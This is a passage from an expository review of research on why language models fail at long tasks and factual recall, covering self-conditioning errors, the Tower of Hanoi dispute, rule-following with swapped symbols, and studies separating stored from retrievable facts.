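If inaccuracies accumulate, a model can look flawless on short tasks and then fail suddenly on longer ones, even though its method hasn't changed. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight repetitive tasks, using three thinking models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, but deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. The fit is good evidence for the shape of the curve, but weaker evidence that attention is the cause, because Raju and Netrapalli inferred the mechanism from the models' answers.

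### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Accuracy in the running-total task might fall because the conversation gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, or made a chosen proportion of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the last total shown, so an old mistake didn't automatically make the new answer wrong.

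Length did matter for the smaller models, which were less accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was correct. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect in that condition. But the large models also got worse as the researchers put more errors into the conversation.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that training teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of the text so far, and that when a conversation is full of wrong totals, another wrong total is likely.

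If that is right, self-conditioning is at least partly a failure of control. The sum at turn 100 is no harder than the sum at turn 1, but the earlier conversation now makes a competing response more likely, much as the written words did in the long Stroop lists. An experiment designed to isolate execution has therefore probably measured some control as well.

More realistic tasks show signs of the same problem. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. In one failed run, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough estimates because it is often hard to tell which step of such a task was the mistake.

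Showing the model only the most recent turns helped a lot, but this remedy suits a running total unusually well, because the only earlier information the model needs is the last total. Asking models to recheck their work gave mixed results. Some improved at first and then ran out of room for text, while others made new mistakes during the check. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agent research, reports more generally that without outside feedback, self-correction doesn't reliably improve a model's reasoning and can make it worse.

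### What thinking changes

Thinking eliminated self-conditioning in the Qwen models that Sinha and colleagues tested. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong.

It isn't clear why. These models were trained to think with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results and may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The software also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, and the models' new thinking didn't refer to their old answers. Ordinary Gemma models still copied the errors when they reasoned step by step, so writing out the steps doesn't seem to be enough. But that comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to generate the earlier reasoning artificially.

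Thinking also lets a model do far more in one turn. In another experiment, models received many words at once and had to report only the final total. Without thinking, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. The table shows the longest lists that thinking models got right at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Numbers added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
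| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If the horizon formula held, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps, and Gemini's about one in 540. These are 2025 models, and *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) suggests that execution is now an even smaller obstacle. It compares how models do on 57 mathematics problems with and without a sketch of the solution. With the sketch, GPT-5.5 completed 162 of 171 attempts within one block of reasoning and 168 within eight. Execution mattered more for Anthropic's Opus, and taking it into account made Opus's results easier to predict.

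None of this shows that models can find a good plan for themselves. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) traces failures on long tasks to short-sighted early choices, from which models rarely recovered. This happened even in fully predictable environments, and making the model look several moves ahead helped substantially. So when a model fails a long task without being given a plan, the cause may be poor planning rather than poor execution.

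### Steps and hours

The research organisation METR measures task length differently, by how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the method. METR times people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

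METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) put the time horizon of the best models of the time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at around 50 minutes. It had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

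There is no good way to convert GPT-5's 2,176 steps into hours. Looking up and adding a number might take a person a few seconds, while METR's tasks, mostly in software, mix planning, knowledge and execution. The running-total result also uses an 80% threshold, while METR uses 50%.

The biggest difference is that METR's agents can run code, see what went wrong and try again. A programming job that takes a person an hour can involve many steps, and an agent is much more likely to finish it by catching its mistakes than by making none. METR's results therefore show that agents can complete long tasks despite any errors they make, but not that self-conditioning has gone away.

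METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its tasks are self-contained, and that a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer, rather than for someone who already knows the project. In the November update, models did worse where success was harder to check. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, a failure that better execution alone wouldn't fix.

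### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Before the running-total study, a paper from Apple had started a long argument about what a model's failure on a long task means. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested thinking models on four puzzles and concluded that their reasoning collapses once a puzzle becomes complex enough.

The best known of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 moves for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks and began to fail at around eight. As puzzles approached the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, models also began to use fewer reasoning tokens,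 although they had plenty left.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The same thing happened with a less familiar puzzle, which involves swapping the positions of red and blue checkers. Shojaee and colleagues took this as further evidence of a limit on reasoning, since following an algorithm should be much easier than inventing one.

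Sinha and colleagues interpret the same result as a failure of execution. The models started on the correct solution and followed it for many moves, so they must have known the plan. This is the better explanation for the Tower of Hanoi. If the models had failed because they didn't know the method, giving it to them should have helped.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models hadn't failed in any interesting sense. Some of them stopped early and wrote that they were doing so to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did this with high accuracy, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This is good evidence that the models knew the method, but little evidence that they could have carried it out themselves, because a computer would run the program.

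The models' output limits don't explain the failures either. Lawsen calculates that a complete list of moves for 12 disks would fit within those limits, and concedes that most of the models failed before reaching nine disks. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. They also reran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness in its choice of tokens, and its accuracy still collapsed.

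In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of the answer was the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still struggled at about eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the original study had marked models wrong on cases they could not have solved. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases, but replied that models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

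Accumulated small errors alone don't explain why a model can make 31 correct moves in one puzzle but not 11 in another. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini easily solved River Crossing for 100 pairs with a four-person boat, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. That looks like a planning problem, though Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may instead have seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

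The Tower of Hanoi mostly tests whether a model can carry out a method it already knows, while the harder River Crossing cases test whether it can find one that works. Both are called "reasoning", which is why the two sides could look at the same failures and disagree about what had failed.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed how much success on the Tower of Hanoi depends on catching errors. Their system used fairly small, non-reasoning models and solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake.

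The system divides the puzzle into single moves and gives each one to a fresh call to the model, which sees only what it needs for that move. It then asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. It also discards answers with warning signs such as bad formatting. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins the vote with probability

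1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and no voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is effectively zero. If each move must win by a lead of three votes, the chance is about 34%, and with a lead of four it is about 99%. The horizon formula still applies to the whole run, but voting makes each step much more accurate.

Voting did little for the models in the running-total task, probably in part because the votes were not fresh calls. Voting cancels out random errors, but voters that all read the same conversation full of mistakes are likely to make the same errors.

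This success depended on outside help. The researchers decided in advance what counted as a step, and an ordinary program passed the position of the disks from each call to the next and counted the votes. The language model still chose every move without a solver, but the program supplied the record-keeping and error correction that a single long answer lacks.

### Explaining a procedure without following it

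In *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and calculated that 9.11 − 9.9 = 0.21. When asked how to compare decimals, it explained the method correctly, using the same two numbers as an example and getting them right. GPT-4o also gave the wrong answer but explained the method correctly.

Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome", after patients whose brain systems fail to coordinate. The example clearly supports the narrower claim that a model can describe a procedure correctly and then not use it. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model will carry the procedure out.

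The example is less useful for identifying the cause. In software, version 9.11 comes after version 9.9, and GPT-4o's answer mentioned version numbers. The model may have been able to compare decimals but followed the familiar ordering of versions instead, which would make this a failure of control. Comparing 9.91 with 9.11 would be a useful check, because 9.91 is larger whether the numbers are read as decimals or versions.

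Zhang goes much further and argues that the design of language models makes exact execution impossible. In this account, attention can identify the numbers and the operation, but the network's feed-forward layers have to produce the result, and they can only approximate exact operations by fitting patterns. Zhang also claims that training to predict the next token provides no way for a learned instruction to guide the calculation. Zhang concludes that the problem will persist as models grow, unless their architecture changes.

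Later results count heavily against this as a claim about what models can do. GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, and GPT-5.5 nearly always completed a mathematical solution from a sketch. Zhang's analysis excludes tools and thinking, and treats thinking as working around the limit rather than removing it. But thinking is text that the same kind of network generates and then uses. Zhang even cites a proof that a transformer can solve any problem a logic circuit can solve if it generates as many intermediate steps as the circuit has parts.

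The evidence doesn't settle the remaining claim, that a model can't execute exactly without thinking. In the running-total experiments, the best model without thinking managed only about six additions in a single turn. Such models also couldn't multiply even two small grids of numbers. But Sinha and colleagues point out that a transformer could in theory learn to add a list of numbers without writing anything down, so a model's failure to do so may reflect its training rather than a limit of the architecture.

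Zhang may still be right in one sense. A network that makes one error in 10,000 steps is less reliable than a pocket calculator, which follows its rules exactly every time. For a payroll system, that difference could justify handing the arithmetic to a program. But a low error rate is an engineering problem, which is very different from being unable to follow a procedure at all.

### Unfamiliar rules and rules that contradict a habit

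If habit causes the trouble with 9.11, models should find it easier to follow a strange new rule than one that contradicts what they have learned. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, using the PLSemanticsBench benchmark. They gave 11 models short programs in a simplified version of C, along with formal rules defining every operation, and asked for the final value of each variable.

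The rules came in three versions. In the ordinary version, "+" meant addition. In the second, symbols from an ancient script, which models have rarely seen, replaced the familiar ones, and the rules defined each one. In the third, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so "+" meant subtraction and "<" meant "greater than".

These versions closely match the conditions of the Stroop study. The ordinary rules are congruent with a model's knowledge of C, the swapped rules are incongruent, and the ancient symbols are like the strings of Xs.

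The table shows accuracy on the simplest programs with the more detailed of two sets of rules.

| Model | Ordinary symbols | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 77% | 48% | 2% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |

In the clearest case, QwQ learned new symbols from the prompt and used them correctly in most programs, but it almost never did so when familiar symbols had their meanings swapped. Most models had passed a multiple-choice test on the notation, including the swapped version, so they could read the rules. Longer prompts can't explain why the swapped version was harder, because the new symbols took up more tokens than the swapped ones.

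Asking ordinary models to reason step by step helped a lot with familiar symbols but not with swapped ones. Llama 3.3's score rose from 25% to 77% with familiar symbols but fell from 5% to 2% with swapped ones. Step-by-step reasoning can help a model keep track of a calculation, but the model may still read "+" as "plus" at every step.

These failures are not inevitable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the swapped rules almost as well as the ordinary ones. That result is hard to reconcile with Zhang's claim that instructions can't guide execution. But on much more complex, automatically generated programs, the model's accuracy was 69% with ordinary symbols, 47% with unfamiliar ones and 39% with swapped ones. Having more to keep track of evidently made it harder both to resist the habit and to use the new symbols.

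Another task separates control from execution more sharply. Models had to list every rule they applied and the value of every variable after each step. Gemini got the whole list right for 32% of programs with ordinary symbols and 35% with swapped ones, so the conflicting meanings did not lower its accuracy. It still made at least one mistake in about two-thirds of the programs. Gemini's remaining problem on this task was execution, whereas QwQ's on the simpler task was mainly control.

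### When beliefs interfere with logic

Swapping the meaning of "+" conflicts with what a model has learned about a symbol, and ordinary arguments can similarly conflict with what it has learned about the world. An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Validity depends only on the argument's form, not on whether the conclusion is believable.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
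|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Penguins are birds. So penguins have feathers. | All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. So penguins can fly. |
| Invalid | All birds have feathers. Penguins have feathers. So penguins are birds. | All birds lay eggs. Crocodiles lay eggs. So crocodiles are birds. |

People tend to accept the invalid argument about penguins because its conclusion is true, and to reject the valid one because its conclusion is false. Psychologists call this a content effect, and language models show it too. The other two arguments are congruent, because belief and logic lead to the same answer.

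Content effects make it hard to treat knowledge and rule-following as separate parts that fail independently. Someone who had never heard of penguins would have no reason to favour either conclusion about them. The error depends on knowing that penguins are flightless birds, so teaching a model more facts about penguins would not fix it and could make the model do worse on the incongruent arguments.

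Teaching the model more logic would not help either if it already knows the rule. Invented words can test whether it does because, like the ancient symbols, they come with no prior beliefs. "All daxes are wugs. Blips are wugs. So blips are daxes" has the same form as the invalid argument about penguins, but nobody has any beliefs about blips. A model that rejects this argument but accepts the one about penguins can apply the rule, and fails when its knowledge favours a different answer. If it accepts both, it probably has a problem with the rule itself.

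## When a model gets a fact wrong, is the fact missing or out of reach?

The experiments on control and execution mostly avoided relying on stored facts, either by using very simple materials or by putting the facts in the prompt. But many questions people ask a model depend on facts it has stored. When it gets one wrong, the fact may be missing from its parameters, or the model may have stored it but failed to retrieve it.

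### Errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of hallucination, meaning plausible but false output. A model may hallucinate because its parameters don't contain the correct answer, or it may give a wrong answer even though they do.

To decide whether a model knew an answer, Simhi and colleagues showed it three sample questions with answers, then asked it the question six times. One response used the most likely token at every step, and the other five allowed some randomness. If all six responses contained the correct answer, they counted the model as knowing it. If none did, they counted the error as ignorance. They left out cases where only some responses were correct, since the cause of an error is harder to identify there.

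They then put the known questions into new prompts. The mildest contained an instruction to give factual and precise answers, and the harshest began with three wrongly answered questions. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got 4–24% of the known questions wrong, with the highest rates after the wrong examples. Even the mildest prompt caused some errors. With it, Llama 3.1 changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear, which is correct, to the Arctic fox.

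The two kinds of error also responded differently to prompting. Adding a sentence that asked the model to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text" fixed between 9% and 51% of the errors made despite knowledge, depending on the model and prompt, but never more than about 3% of the errors made from ignorance.

That contrast is partly built into the definitions. If a model has failed a question six times, adding one more sentence is unlikely to help it answer correctly, whether the fact is missing or hard to reach. *HACK* (2025), a follow-up, used a similar test of knowledge and found both kinds of error in several models and datasets. But a test that relies only on questions can't distinguish a missing fact from one the question fails to elicit, so it counts both as ignorance.

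### Separate tests for storage and recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate facts a model never stored ("empty shelves") from facts it stored but can't reach ("lost keys"). Its benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each fact.

One of the paper's examples is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. For this fact, the ten questions would look like this:

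| Questions | What the model receives | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| One completion | The article's text, cut off just before the name of the club | Encoding |
| One question in context | The same text, with a question in place of the unfinished sentence | Encoding |
| Two direct questions | "Where did Oasis play their first show?" in two wordings | Recall |
| Two reverse questions | "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" in two wordings | Recall |
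| Four multiple-choice questions | The direct and reverse questions, each with four possible answers | Recognition |

A direct question asks for whatever comes later in the Wikipedia text, in this case the club. A reverse question gives the club and asks for the band.

Calderon and colleagues gave the questions to 13 models, with and without thinking, and collected eight answers to each. Another model graded the answers. A question's grade, g(q), is the share of correct answers, leaving out any that were too vague to judge:

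g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

If a model answers "the Boardwalk" five times, answers wrongly twice and once answers only "a club in Manchester", the vague answer isn't counted and its grade is 5/7, or about 0.71. This is a pass, because it is above 0.5.

The two main definitions use this grade in different ways:

- A model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding questions without thinking.
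- A model *knows* a fact if it passes all four recall questions.

The encoding test excludes thinking because a model that thinks might work out the answer from other facts. It could reason that Oasis formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known club in the city, and that new bands often played there. It would then name the right venue even if it had never stored where the first gig took place.

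Combining the two definitions gives five knowledge profiles. The table shows the share of facts in each profile for three of the models.

| Profile | What the model can do | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encodes the fact and knows it without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
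| Recall failure | Encodes the fact but doesn't know it, even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | Neither encodes nor knows the fact | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | Doesn't encode the fact but knows it with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

### Nearly everything stored, much of it hard to reach

Calderon and colleagues report that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts tested. Without thinking, the models couldn't recall 26–34% of the facts. (The paper's introduction gives 25–33%, but the range in its results section fits the table better.) With thinking, they still couldn't recall 11–12%.

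In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

GPT-5.2 encoded 92% of the facts, slightly fewer than the older GPT-5. But even for GPT-5.2, recall failures accounted for over 70% of the facts it got wrong. So when one of these models gets a Wikipedia fact wrong, it has probably still encoded the fact.

Smaller models store far fewer facts. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Recall failures grew over the same range, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model bigger helps it store facts but doesn't necessarily help it recall them.

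The paper's own figures give a more favourable picture of model size. A model can't fail to recall a fact it never encoded, so a model that encodes more facts has more opportunities for recall failure. A fairer measure is the share of encoded facts that a model can recall directly. That share rose from about 6% in the smallest Gemma model to about 47% in the largest, which is still less than half.

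### Rare facts and reversed questions

Language models do badly on obscure facts, and the usual explanation is that they never learned those facts properly. To test this, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular pages | Rarely visited pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
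| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |

The model had stored nearly as many of the obscure facts, but it had much more trouble producing them. All the frontier models showed this pattern. The three smallest Gemma models did not, because they hadn't stored many of the obscure facts.

Models had similar trouble with reversed questions. A model may state correctly that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk but fail to name the band that first played there, a weakness that researchers call the reversal curse. GPT-5 could answer the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but the reverse questions for only 74%. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions.

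The disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared with multiple choice. Nine models did better on them than on the direct questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the association in both directions and have difficulty only in producing the answer.

The multiple-choice result doesn't quite show that. Once "Oasis" appears among the options, the model can recall where Oasis first played and check whether that matches the question, which would require only a one-way link from the band to the club. The result does show that the model has the fact and that seeing the right name can bring it out, much as hearing the first sounds of a word helped stroke patients name a picture.

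Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of obscure facts by 20 points and of popular facts by 11. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between the two question types from nine points to two.

### Why would thinking help with a simple fact?

Thinking is obviously useful for a long calculation, but the name of a club doesn't need to be worked out in steps. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking might also help a model recall such a fact.

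Thinking might simply make a model's answers more varied. A model that names the wrong club eight times out of eight might then name the right one twice, without becoming reliable. This fits the results for the Gemma models, which were only instructed to reason step by step. They got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently. It doesn't fit the results for the models that were trained to think, because thinking increased the number of questions they answered correctly almost every time.

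Another possibility is that the model infers the answer from related facts, as in the chain of reasoning about Manchester clubs. The third is that thinking helps the model reach a fact it has stored. Calderon and colleagues favour this last explanation because thinking helped much more when the fact was encoded. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that direct recall had missed, but only 5–20% of the facts that weren't encoded. They acknowledge that inference could produce part of this difference, since a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

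Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that thinking lets a model recall simple facts that are otherwise practically unreachable. They identify two mechanisms. The extra tokens give the network more computation before it answers, and related facts it writes along the way can help it recall the right one. For instance, writing "Oasis came from Manchester" may make "the Boardwalk" easier to produce.

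The second mechanism is risky because the model may invent the related facts. Gekhman and colleagues found that an invented fact in the thinking made a false final answer more likely, and that they could improve accuracy by favouring lines of reasoning without invented facts.

Models also don't seem to use thinking for recall as well as they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on two standard sets of factual questions and found that they don't do their best recall reasoning by default, but that reinforcement learning improves it. This is consistent with recall being partly a skill that a model can learn separately from the facts.

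### Does finishing a Wikipedia passage show that a model has a fact?

All these results depend on the test for encoding, and memorising text may be an easy way to pass it. A model might continue a familiar passage with "the Boardwalk" because it has memorised the wording, just as someone can recite the next line of a poem without being able to answer a question about it. Such a model may not have stored anything it could use to answer a question.

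Calderon and colleagues accept that they are measuring memorisation. They argue that if a model can reproduce a fact in its original setting, the information must be in its parameters. That is a reasonable claim about storage. But the test is lenient, and some of the "lost keys" may be facts that the model never had in a usable form.

The thinking results are the best reply to this objection. If finishing the passage showed only that a model had memorised the wording, it shouldn't predict so well which facts thinking can recover. This reply works only for the facts that thinking did recover, and memorised wording remains a plausible explanation for the 11–12% that frontier models never recalled.

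The passage, typically about 100 words long, may also make guessing easier. A mention of Manchester, for example, narrows down the possible clubs. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing facts that were hard to guess and making sure the answer didn't appear earlier in the passage.

The two definitions also set different standards. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as known only if it passes all four of the others. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, with or without the passage, independently of the others. It would meet the standard for encoding 99% of the time and the standard for knowing only 66% of the time. That gap would look like a serious recall problem even though every question was equally hard.

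Results for the same fact are certainly not independent, so the real distortion must be smaller. GPT-5's score on direct questions gives a better idea of how much of the recall problem remains without this distortion. These questions have the same answer as the passage, and a model had to pass only two of them, but GPT-5 still failed on about 17% of the facts it had encoded. The recall problem is therefore real, but the headline figure of about a third is partly due to the strict definition of knowing.

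The researchers also checked whether their other choices had produced the results:

- Raising the pass mark as high as 0.99 changed the exact percentages, but frontier models still encoded nearly all the facts, and thinking still recovered more than 10% of them.
- Other ways of handling vague answers made little difference.
- A second grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 answers.
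- Reverse questions remained harder when the researchers included facts that a model hadn't encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.
- The researchers examined 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 as faulty.

These checks make it unlikely that grading errors or an arbitrary pass mark explain the findings. But they can't show that finishing a passage is a good measure of usable knowledge, because none of them compares it with another test of what a model has stored.

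These results also can't show that models store other kinds of facts as well as they store Wikipedia's. Developers are likely to give Wikipedia priority in training, and even its least visited pages cover subjects that someone thought worth an article. The researchers also dropped questions for which a web search didn't support a single clear answer, which probably favoured well-documented facts. They acknowledge that their findings may not extend beyond Wikipedia. A company's internal price list or an event from last week could easily be missing from a model, and the figure of 95–98% is little help in estimating how often such facts are missing.

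### Errors that disappear when the question changes

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) classify errors by asking a model the same question in many ways and checking whether it ever answers correctly. They don't try to test directly whether the model has stored the fact. The variants include up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions about how to answer, and five settings for the randomness of the output, all without adding hints.

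If at least one variant produces the correct answer, Kim and colleagues call the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. The model can produce the fact, so a semantic illusion is not a gap in semantic knowledge, despite its name.

If the model is confidently wrong every time, the error is a confabulation. If it is never right but at least one answer expresses uncertainty, the error counts as expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues don't regard as hallucination.

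They applied this scheme to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 12 billion. The table shows how the errors divided with ten paraphrases, and how the split changed when one instruction invited the model to say "I don't know".

| Type of error | Without the invitation | With the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

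Nearly two-thirds of the errors disappeared under some rewording. Most of the confabulations turned into expressed uncertainty once the models were allowed to be unsure, but this change is less dramatic than it looks because a single "I don't know" is enough to change the label.

The criterion for a semantic illusion is also lenient, because a single correct answer is enough. For the typical semantic illusion, only 13% of the paraphrases led to a correct answer with Llama and 17% with Gemma. Some of those successes could be luck. A model with an independent 10% chance of guessing the answer on each try would be right at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time.

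The labels predict which errors other methods can fix, so luck probably isn't the whole explanation. Methods based on a model's uncertainty didn't use the paraphrases, yet they corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that added outside knowledge did better on confabulations, correcting about 20%.

Kim and colleagues asked whether any rewording could correct a particular wrong answer. Calderon and colleagues instead tested whether one style of question works better on average, and found no significant difference between wording close to Wikipedia's and more natural wording in any of 104 tests. Both findings can be true if a new wording fixes some answers and spoils about as many others.

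The two studies also show why an error that survives every rewording doesn't necessarily mean the fact is missing. Both tested Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters. For about a third of the facts they tested, Calderon and colleagues found that the model could reproduce the fact in its original passage but couldn't reliably answer questions about it, even with step-by-step reasoning. Some of those failures would look like confabulations in a test that only reworded the question. Kim and colleagues allow for this by defining a confabulation as a sign that knowledge is either absent or inaccessible.

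### Facts that a model can recall but doesn't use

A model can produce each fact when asked for it and still fail a question that depends on it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a short biography that could fit either scientist, then one detail that ruled one of them out. In a simplified example from the paper, the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the description says the physicist did not formulate special relativity.

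The researchers also asked two separate questions about the decisive detail, one for each scientist. If a model chose the wrong person because it didn't know the facts, it should have failed those questions too.

| Model | Wrong choices | Share of wrong choices with both facts known | Share with neither fact known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 60.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 36.3% | 5.0% |
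| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 53.0% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 80.4% | 0.0% |

Across all eight combinations of model and thinking level, the model had learned both facts in 36–80% of its wrong choices and neither fact in at most 5.5%. The errors almost disappeared when the prompt included both scientists' profiles, so the difficulty wasn't in comparing the two people. The questions were written partly with Gemini, so its low error rate is hard to compare with the others, but every model family made some errors despite having learned both facts.

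Hu and colleagues think that a common association overrides the detail that should decide the question. For example, "special relativity" might pull a model towards Einstein despite the word "not". Fame alone doesn't explain the errors, because models made fewer of them when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The researchers suggest that more specific associations are responsible, such as those between a person and an award or institution. The errors would then be control failures like those seen in the Stroop task. This remains a hypothesis because the researchers couldn't examine the models' training data or internal workings.

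The paper's other test makes the same explanation more plausible because the prompt states the detail that matters. The test poses 500 everyday choices in which a familiar association suggests the wrong action. A similar example in the paper asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On the 500 questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model without thinking.

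### Why recall failures fit neither explanation

The errors with the scientists and the car wash look like failures of control, while an encoding failure is clearly a failure of knowledge. A recall failure partly resembles both.

A model may be unable to name the band that first played at the Boardwalk even when it can finish a sentence stating this fact in an article about Oasis. This resembles a knowledge problem because the model lacks something it needs to answer, but training it on more such articles may be unnecessary. It also hasn't clearly broken a rule or given in to a habit, and it may understand exactly what the question asks.

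Some psychologists would still call this a control problem, since people need control to retrieve weak associations, and obscure facts are plausibly weakly associated. But the stroke patients with poor control named familiar and unfamiliar objects equally badly, while models have much more trouble with obscure facts. WikiProfile can't show whether this is a control problem, because it measures how often recall fails, not whether the model retrieves a tempting wrong answer instead.

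The solver in a neurosymbolic hybrid can't read facts out of the language model's parameters. Even with a correct rule for matching bands to venues, it couldn't get from "the Boardwalk" to "Oasis" unless someone supplied the fact that connects them or the model produced it.

Reversed questions are a partial exception. Once a database records that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, a simple program can look up that fact by band or by venue. A hybrid could therefore avoid the reversal curse for any fact the model had already given in the forward direction. But to build that database from the model's own knowledge, someone would first have to think of asking the model about Oasis.

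## Do models that define a concept correctly also use it correctly?

Knowing where Oasis first played only requires being able to produce one name, but knowing what a haiku is involves several abilities. Someone who has the concept can say that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables, recognise one they have never seen, supply a missing word, and write one about a bicycle. The concept is a rule for handling any number of new cases, and a person or a model can store the definition as a fact without being able to use that rule.

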